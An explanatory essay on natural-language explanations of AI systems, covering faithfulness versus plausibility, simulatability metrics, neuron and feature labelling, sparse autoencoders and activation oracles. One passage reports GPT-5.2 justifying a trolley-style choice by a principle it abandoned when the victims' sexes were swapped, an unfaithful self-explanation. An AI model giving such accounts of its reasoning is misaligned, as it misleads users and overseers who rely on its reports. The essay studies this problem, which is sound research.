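# Natural-language explanations of AI systems and their effect on understanding and prediction

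## What does it mean to explain an AI system in words, and how can we tell whether it helped?

A natural-language explanation of an AI system is a short text, in ordinary words, about what the system computes or why it produced a particular output. It can be written by a person, by the system itself, or by a second AI model that has examined the first. People want such explanations because developers don't write the rules that a neural network follows. A training procedure sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and an engineer can inspect every one and still not know why the system turned down a loan application.

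A model can also do well on tests and still be unsafe to use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people ask for explanations when the score a model is trained to improve differs from what they want from it in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk. The sentence "asthma lowers the predicted risk" would have alarmed a doctor, while an accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem.

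### What sits between the words

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce one number. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a model as turning words into long lists of numbers and then back into words. The list computed at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation, and each neuron in that layer supplies one of its numbers.

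Trying to read an activation one number at a time, by finding out what each neuron stands for, mostly fails. According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each neuron helps represent a great many of them (summarised in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

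A single number from an activation may not show which concept is present, even when the activation has only two numbers. Suppose three concepts are represented by arrows of length 1 that start at the same point, 120 degrees apart, with the first pointing right. The first arrow has a horizontal value of 1 and the other two both have −0.5, so someone who sees only a horizontal value of −0.5 can't tell which of those two concepts is present. They would need the direction of the whole arrow. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in activation space that they take to stand for one concept, and a real activation has far more than two numbers, which leaves room for many more such directions. Features don't come with names, so a person or another model has to look through the inputs on which a feature is most active and write down what they have in common.

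### A part, a state or a reason

An explanation in words can be about one part of the network, what a particular activation contains, or why the model behaved as it did. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld retell, can illustrate all three. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a question that takes two steps. Before the model answered "Austin", a feature associated with Texas became active.

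"This feature responds to Texas" is a claim about a part, and it covers every input the model might ever receive. "At this point the model's internal state includes Texas" is a claim about a single activation. "The model answered Austin because it had first identified the state as Texas" is a claim about cause, and it needs the most evidence. Texas could have been present in the activation and played no role in the answer, for instance if the model had simply memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin. So the researchers intervened. They suppressed the Texas feature, put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". (Strictly, the features belonged to a more readable stand-in network trained to imitate the model, though the changed answer came from the model itself.)

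Šekrst and Geld worry about readers who treat a description of a state as a reason for behaviour. Their criticism concerns the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one puts an activation into words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. They argue that a sentence can carry enough information to identify the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

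"Interpretability", the usual name for this field, also covers several ideas, which Lipton argues have little in common. Some people mean transparency, an understanding of how the model works. That could require a model small enough for a person to step through every calculation, parts that each have an intuitive meaning, or guarantees about how the training algorithm behaves. Others mean post-hoc explanation, which is useful information extracted after the fact, whether or not it shows how the model works. Most explanations in words are post-hoc, although a label for a neuron or a feature is meant to give part of the model a meaning. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, since the process by which a person makes a decision may be separate from the one by which they explain it. Post-hoc explanations of a model may therefore be useful, as human explanations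 can be, but there is fairly good reason to doubt that they describe how it reached its output.

### Four effects on a reader

An explanation of an AI system may make readers feel that they understand the system, convince them, describe the system accurately, or help them predict what it will do. People often talk as if an explanation that does one of these things does all four.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation's plausibility can therefore vary with its audience even though its faithfulness stays the same.

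People can feel that they understand an AI system even when they can barely predict what it will do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. The explanations were highlighted regions, with no words, and the researchers controlled how much of each highlight covered the part of the curve that decided the class. With fully correct highlights, participants predicted 69% of cases correctly, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 55% overlap, they predicted 52.5% correctly, where guessing gives 50%, yet 37% still agreed that they understood. Their advantage over guessing fell from 19 points to 2.5, while the share who felt they understood fell by just over a third.

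It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If one model is trained to make decisions and another to write reasons in the style of human-written ones, the second will produce convincing text that has no connection to how the first works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Self-explanations, a model's own accounts of its answers, can also be plausible but unfaithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model's answer was to stay on course, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped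 the sexes, its answer was to swerve.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a model's raw weights as an extreme example of faithfulness on its own. The weights describe the model perfectly by definition, but no human reader can use them. The pneumonia model's "Asthma lowers the risk" is a milder example. It was faithful, and a doctor who accepted it would have predicted the model's outputs better, but it sounds medically wrong.

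An explanation that improves prediction without being faithful is harder to find, and Jacovi and Goldberg had to invent one. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers whose highlights look more sensible, so they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model.

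Faithfulness is the property most people want from an explanation, and it is the hardest of the four to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate it will not work, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also expect every explanation to be unfaithful on some inputs, because it is simpler than the model it explains. It therefore makes sense to ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs.

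### Testing an explanation by prediction

An explanation's effect on prediction, at least, can be measured. The usual test is counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation of one answer helps a reader predict what the model would do on a changed input. (Lipton's simulatability, in which a person steps through a whole model by hand, is much stricter.) Chen and colleagues illustrate the test with a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers yes for penguins, and if it does, the explanation led to a correct prediction. In one of their real cases, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork. Each step is coherent, and a reader would expect the model to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered no.

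Changing the input matters because an explanation often reveals the answer it accompanies. If a text ends "so this review is negative", a reader can guess "negative" without understanding the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure to control for this leakage. Asking about a different case is another way to address it. This also weakens the punctuation trick, since the reader has an explanation only for the original case and must apply something from it to the new one.

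A high prediction score is weak evidence by itself that an explanation helped. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the readers who predict the studied model's answers. On several datasets, readers matched the model on more than 70% of test cases given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. The model had answered half of the test cases incorrectly, so a reader who always gave the right answer would have scored only 50%. The readers were solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the model. Replacing the answer names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this, but then an explanation can raise the score just by revealing which name belongs to which label. A dummy explanation that did only this beat every other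 concept-based method in the comparison.

So we should measure uplift, which is how much better readers predict a model's behavior with an explanation than with all the same information but no explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, test this in two phases. In the first, readers see the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up question. The second phase adds only the explanation. If the first phase left out the model's original answer, the measured gain would include whatever readers can infer from that answer, which may be quite a lot when the two questions are closely related.

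Take an invented example. A reader predicts a model's answers on 100 changed cases and gets 70 right without explanations. With them, the reader gets 79. The uplift is 9 percentage points. Since only 30 cases were left to gain, the explanations delivered 30% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues call this second figure normalized simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without) = (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

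A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made the reader's predictions worse. Dividing by the room for improvement makes it possible to compare readers with different baselines, but it also makes the result unstable when the baseline is high. For a reader who starts at 98 out of 100, one more correct prediction raises the value by 0.5.

If the reader instead gets explanations deliberately taken from other cases and scores 72, then 2 of the 9 points did not depend on having the right explanation, and only 7 come from its content. *MetaShare* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, applies the same logic in a control condition that shuffles descriptions of past failures among the records. The agent reads the same kind of text at about the same length, but the descriptions no longer match the records.

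The 2 points may come from extra text prompting a more careful reading, but an explanation from another case can also contain something true of the model in general, such as that it gives great weight to age. A mismatched explanation can also mislead. If the score had dropped to 66, the 13-point gap between the right and mismatched explanations would overstate how much the right ones help compared with having none. A study therefore needs to compare the right explanations with both no explanation and mismatched ones.

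A net gain of nine points over 100 cases could mean that the explanations corrected 9 predictions and spoiled none, or that they corrected 20 and spoiled 11. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates these two effects and finds cases of each. A real study would also need many more than 100 cases, because at that size chance typically moves a score near 70% by four or five points. Using the same cases in every condition removes some of this random variation.

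### Where prediction and understanding come apart

A true explanation can fail this test if the questions depend on information it doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is entirely faithful, the reader also needs to know what the model has stored about dollar bills to predict its answer. Similarly, an explanation of how a model treats income will look useless if the test cases change only the postcode.

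The result also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth gave the same explanations to AI readers and measured an average gain of about 31 points for a weaker reader and about 15 for a stronger one, because the stronger reader already predicted more of the answers without explanations. Human readers differ too. Baer and colleagues found that even with fully correct highlights, one group of participants scored well above chance and another close to it. The highlights showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other.

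People can predict an AI's outputs well and still misunderstand how it works. In that same condition, 23 people predicted at least 16 of 20 test cases correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of them named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. Probably fewer than 11 misunderstood the pattern, because some may have known the rule but struggled to describe the shape of a curve.

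The text itself can also become less true as it becomes more useful. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions from NLAs trained by the established recipe became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour while containing more and more details that nothing in the context supported.

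## How well can a short phrase describe one part of a neural network?

The shortest explanations in words are labels for single parts of a network, such as "days of the week" for one neuron. A label is a claim about every input the network could receive, which makes it fairly easy to test. Researchers can run texts that mention days of the week and texts that don't through the model, and see when the neuron "fires" (has a high output).

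Early labelling software could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of neurons in image models. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that make it fire most strongly, with the relevant regions marked. A captioning model then proposes phrases for what the regions have in common. The researchers trained this model on descriptions that people wrote of such image sets for about 20,000 neurons.

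The likeliest caption is often too general, so MILAN picks the phrase d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here E is the set of image regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for neurons in general. One neuron in the paper fires at patches of grass near animals. Suppose people would use "grass" for its regions 10% of the time and for neurons in general 5% of the time, and would use "grass near animals" 8% and 0.01% of the time. "Grass" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −0.68, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

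On networks it wasn't trained on, MILAN produced descriptions closer to human ones than older methods did. But it described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left out cupcakes when describing a neuron that fires for both dog faces and cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on its own set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks. A more basic problem is that the people who wrote those descriptions saw only the 15 images that most strongly activated each neuron, so agreement with them doesn't show that a description is true of the neuron.

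### GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested labels against the neurons themselves. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, which has three steps:

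1. **Explain.** The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick the 20 on which a neuron fires most strongly. GPT-4 sees these texts with the neuron's output at each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 gets the label and some text, without the neuron's real outputs, and predicts the output at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real outputs. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

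This is a prediction test, but the reader predicts the output of one neuron rather than the model's answer.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, even when half the test came from the texts on which each neuron fired most. A correlation of 0.147 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's output. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, and scores fell as the models being explained got larger.

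Bills and colleagues also tried to find parts that are easier to describe. They started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated the process. These directions had an average score of 0.718 in the same layer. Words could therefore describe some directions quite well, and the difficulty may have been partly that single neurons are hard to describe. But the procedure selected directions for being easy to explain, so a high score didn't show that GPT-2 XL used them for anything.

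### What the strongest firings hide

A label drawn from a neuron's strongest firings can look much better than it is. Suppose a neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 texts, its label fits 300, and 120 texts are in both groups:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Label doesn't fit | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The label fits 120 of the 200 texts on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 60%. The neuron fires on 120 of the 300 texts the label fits, so the label's precision is 40%. Researchers often combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.48.

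Suppose that GPT-4 wrote the label after seeing the 20 texts on which the neuron fired most strongly, and that the label fits all 20. Anyone who checks the label against those texts will find no errors. The sample leaves out the 80 missed firings because they are weaker, and the 180 false matches because the neuron doesn't fire on them.

Adding a few random texts doesn't help much. The label is wrong on 260 of the 10,000 texts, so five random texts include none of those 260 about 88% of the time. Counting how often the label and the neuron agree doesn't help either. They agree on 97.4% of texts, but a label that fits no text would agree with the neuron on 98%.

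*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 scoring methods can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. The test altered correct labels in each direction and checked whether their scores fell. Only 5 methods passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Scoring labels on a mix of random texts and texts that activate the neuron most strongly, as Bills and colleagues did, failed. So did showing people only the inputs that activate it most strongly and asking whether a label fits, which measures only recall. If a neuron fires only for cats and dogs, "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, though both labels are wrong.

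EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for automated labelling, discusses a similar case in language models, a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI argues that scoring by simulation favours the broad label.

### Two tests of GPT-4's most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues examined the labels that Bills and colleagues' method had rated most highly. They counted roughly 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8, about the top 0.6%, and took a random sample of 300. They asked whether each neuron fires when its label applies and only then, and whether the model uses the neuron to represent what the label names.

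The first test is observational. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for things the neuron fired on and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. Even among the best-rated labels, more than a third of the predicted firings didn't happen, and half of the real firings weren't predicted. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. One labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also fired in a sentence about a doorknob. The labels were still far better than chance, since random pairings of labels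 and neurons had an F1 of zero. But the original scores hardly helped to identify the good labels, since their correlation with F1 among these 300 labels was only 0.1.

Huang and colleagues use an invented example to show how a bad label can score well. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its label covers both "2000" and "2001". The original score used ten texts, the five with the strongest firings and five random ones. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 1 in 2,000. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron fires on only half of what the label covers (a precision of 0.5).

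The second test, an intervention, can show whether the model uses a neuron that responds to a concept. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is" and record the value of a neuron whose label mentions years. They then rerun the first prompt with the neuron set to that value. If the neuron carries the year the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

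Tests of this kind covered about 80,000 labels for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Some tests changed single neurons, and others changed groups of neurons with similar labels. On most tasks, changing the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons, though labels about numbers did somewhat better.

Some neurons in GPT-2 XL had more influence than most of those chosen using GPT-4's labels, so the labels' poor result can't be fully explained by the model spreading each concept over too many neurons for a small group to matter. Huang and colleagues found that no single neuron could change the model's behaviour on any task. But when they chose neurons by how well their outputs tracked the concept in the test inputs, the effects were larger than with the labels. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons chosen this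 way accounted for 80% of the total effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the labels, because the other method used the test inputs.

The results come from one old model and one labelling method, so they don't show how good labels can be. I expect stronger explainers to do better on the first test, but a label that better describes when a neuron fires could still fail the second.

### Sparse autoencoders look for better parts

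If neurons mix several concepts, it makes sense to separate the concepts before naming them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation x and approximates it as a sum of features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and the matching z is how active that feature is. The z values can't be negative, and most are zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ.

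The three arrows 120 degrees apart show why the penalty matters. The second arrow is the activation (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned all three directions can rebuild it with the values 0, 1, 0. But the three arrows add up to zero, so the values 1, 2, 1 rebuild it just as well. The penalty is four times as large for 1, 2, 1, which pushes the autoencoder towards 0, 1, 0, where only the right feature is active.

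Korznikov and colleagues broke activations of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into features from a set of 73,728, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers expected such features to be easier to name than neurons because each should stand for one concept, so the texts that activate it should have something obvious in common. Early optimism is evident in the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). That year, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small models, and sparse autoencoders were later trained on models as large as GPT-4.

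The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) suggests that labelling by language model might work better on features than on neurons because a feature's strongest inputs may represent it better than a neuron's strongest inputs represent the neuron. It also warns that crowd workers who rate labels may prefer simple ones to those that need expert knowledge.

### How researchers score feature labels now

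Simulating a feature's output at every token takes a lot of compute, so most current methods use an easier test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two such tests. In "detection", a language model is given the label and some texts and must identify the texts in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the language model must judge whether the feature is active on those tokens.

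In other methods, a language model writes new texts to fit the label, and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. This is closer to a test of precision, while detection is closer to a test of recall, according to *Semantic Regexes* (2025). Researchers can also turn a feature up or off while the model being studied writes, then check whether the label fits the change in the text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) counts such output-based tests as a separate family because they measure a feature's influence on the model's output.

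Recent scores are much higher than those of 2023, but they are not comparable because they come from different tasks. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.90 for the labels of ordinary sparse autoencoder features, where the task was to pick out texts. The 2023 average of 0.147 for GPT-2 XL's neurons in layer 10 came from predicting a neuron's output token by token, which is harder. A better way to test labelling is to build parts whose correct labels are known in advance.

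Atkinson and Feucht discuss two such tests. The first evaluates SASC, a method that summarises the phrases that most strongly activate part of a system, then checks the summary on newly written text. Its developers built artificial parts that respond to a chosen property, such as sarcasm, and SASC identified 88% of the properties. With much more noise or a narrower choice of texts, it identified about 67%. But SASC drew its texts from the same dataset that supplied the properties, which may have made the task easier. The second evaluates MAIA, an AI agent that designs its own experiments on image models by generating and editing pictures. On artificial neurons, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

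Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders rather than the labels, using data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 feature directions, mixed about 20 at a time into activations of 100 numbers, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs rebuilt the activations with a fraction of variance explained of about 0.71, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Someone auditing a model for a rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore read thousands of accurate labels without finding one for that behaviour.

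### Good labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues tested whether labels would also score well on a network that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A Llama model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to use the labels to identify where the features were active.

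The random networks' features often scored about as well as the trained ones', especially in the larger models, but they scored lower in the smallest. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the researchers gave a trained model new random numbers in place of each token, so the same word looked different every time it appeared.

Even a network with random weights turns "pizza" and "Tuesday" into different lists of numbers, and the lists for "pizza" have something in common whenever the word appears. A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that corresponds to what they have in common, and "the word pizza" will then be a very accurate label for it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood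 for more abstract concepts.

A high score can show that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the concept or does anything useful with it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to reveal a difference between trained and random networks, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained ones. They recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a random network and adding measures of how abstract the features are.

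In a related control, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Labels for these versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. These versions also came close on tests of whether single features match known concepts and whether changing features produces targeted edits. I find this a little less damning than it looks, because in one version a feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for training to find useful directions. But a difference of 0.03 is too small to be evidence that full training found the model's real concepts.

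### Were neurons readable all along?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata had the initial idea for the GPT-4 labelling project and now works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the essay in October 2026. The essay claims that most neurons in modern models can be understood directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to separate them. If that's right, the superposition hypothesis was a poor explanation of why neurons looked so confusing.

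Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model that shaped much of the field's thinking. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that later became common, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger model had several, but they didn't combine unrelated concepts in one neuron.

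The essay also revisits a well-known example in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata helped find it in 2019 and thought it was superposition, but now says that no later part of the network uses the combination.

The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" (presumably a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By comparison, about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in the 2023 project.

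On this view, much of the apparent mess in what a neuron responds to arises because, during training, its response extends from its original pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

That example shows why a neuron can be understandable and still be hard to label. Someone who has watched it develop can see how its jobs are connected, but a reader given only the label "iy" would miss "do it yourself". A label broad enough to cover both might also fit many texts on which the neuron doesn't fire. The 90% is an estimate of how many neurons have a coherent job, so it can't be compared with the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues measured.

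The figure also depends on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how many weak firings are included and what counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. With enough imagination, people can connect almost any two topics, so it would help to know how often the same judges find a single function for neurons in a random network.

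The essay is, by its own description, informal and a working hypothesis, and a companion paper is to cover much larger models. I think the InceptionV1 result is the more persuasive part, because Cammarata changed the architecture while keeping size and data fixed. Some earlier evidence also suggests that architecture matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes a change to the function inside each neuron that raised the share of neurons people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%. However, the change may have made other features harder to find, which a count of readable neurons wouldn't show.

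### Do the parts add up?

Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires doesn't specify what effect the neuron has on the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit well in both cases, but switching the neuron off would have different effects. Similarly, Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons labelled "numbers" could differ in function, since one could detect a number while the other compares two numbers.

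Small errors in the labels can also add up. Suppose a behaviour depends on ten parts, and each part's label gives the right prediction for that part 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the overall prediction, a reader who relies on all ten labels will be right only about 35% of the time. Accuracy may be higher in real networks, since some errors cancel out and some parts are redundant, but we can't work out how much higher from the labels' separate scores.

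To test labels more directly against the model's behaviour, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real outputs with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from its label, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the outputs with their average, which should be much larger if the label is good. The test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The replacement test also covers only one neuron at a time, while the rest of the network runs as usual.

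Labels have been useful for answering narrow questions about a whole model. Hernandez and colleagues studied an image classifier that had learned to rely on misleading text in its training pictures. They used MILAN to find neurons that respond to text, and deleting those neurons made the classifier more accurate on test images where the text no longer matched the right answer. MAIA found neurons that respond to dog breeds regardless of the background, and a simple classifier built on them did better on test images than one built on all the neurons.

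In both cases, the researchers needed the labels only to choose which parts to remove or keep, and they could check the result by running the model. Predicting a model's answer to a new question is much harder, because the reader also has to know how the parts interact.

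## How is a model's internal state turned into sentences?

An activation reflects the combined work of all the earlier layers, so a description of it could save the reader from piecing together labels for separate parts.

Most methods for writing such descriptions put an activation into a prompt where a token's numbers would normally go. When a language model reads text, it first replaces each token with a learned list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the numbers in this list without changing its length, so an activation from the middle of the network fits in the same place. Researchers write a prompt such as "? Please repeat the previous message", put the activation in place of the question mark, and use the model's continuation as the description.

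### The first attempts, without training

In early 2024, two groups tried this on models with no extra training. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) took activations from a Llama 2 chat model, inserted them into an early layer of the same model and asked it to summarise the "message". In one test, the model had read about a text game in which an object was in one of two states. Given only the activation from the object's last mention, the model picked the right state about 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

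A language model tends to continue from whatever it has just written, so an activation that contains only "Mount Everest" might produce the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". SelfIE therefore gives each word a relevancy score, which is the word's probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, given the same earlier words. Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without, while "tourist" has 0.30 and 0.29. The scores are 0.59 and 0.01, so "tourist" probably came from the earlier words.

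In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used several kinds of prompts. One shows the model a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the model will repeat whatever comes next. The researchers also followed the phrase "Alexander the Great" through a model's layers. Descriptions of the last token's activation mentioned Great Britain at first, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The model seemed to need several layers to connect "Great" with the words before it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the point where an activation is inserted can add information, so a description may contain facts that the activation didn't.

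These models had also never learned to read an activation in place of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats this mismatch as inherent in the approach. The obvious remedy is to train the model to read activations.

### Questions with known answers

Training a model to describe activations requires many activations paired with correct descriptions, which nobody can write just by looking at the activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) addressed this by instructing a model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and recording its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant uses, and used the instruction to determine the correct answers.

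Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions and called the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, after the second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the list h that is already there:

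h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars mean length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The formula uses only the direction of the activation v, not its size, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

| What the question is about | Example | Source of the answer |
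|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction planted by the researchers |
| A property of the text | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby words | What were the previous 10 tokens? | The text itself |

Questions about nearby words need no human labels, so researchers can generate them from any text. They also helped with other tasks. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture containing 60% such questions did better on most measures than one with none.

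In every row of the table, someone can find the answer without looking at the activation. This makes the training possible, and it also limits what an oracle can learn. Researchers would most like to ask questions such as whether a model believed a false claim it repeated, but they have no known answers to train on. They have to train the oracle on questions they can already answer and hope that the skill carries over to the ones they can't.

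Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then took the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and gave them to an oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Asked about facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models with no oracle training. The answers appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations. But the models that had learned the biographies could answer over 80% of such questions themselves.

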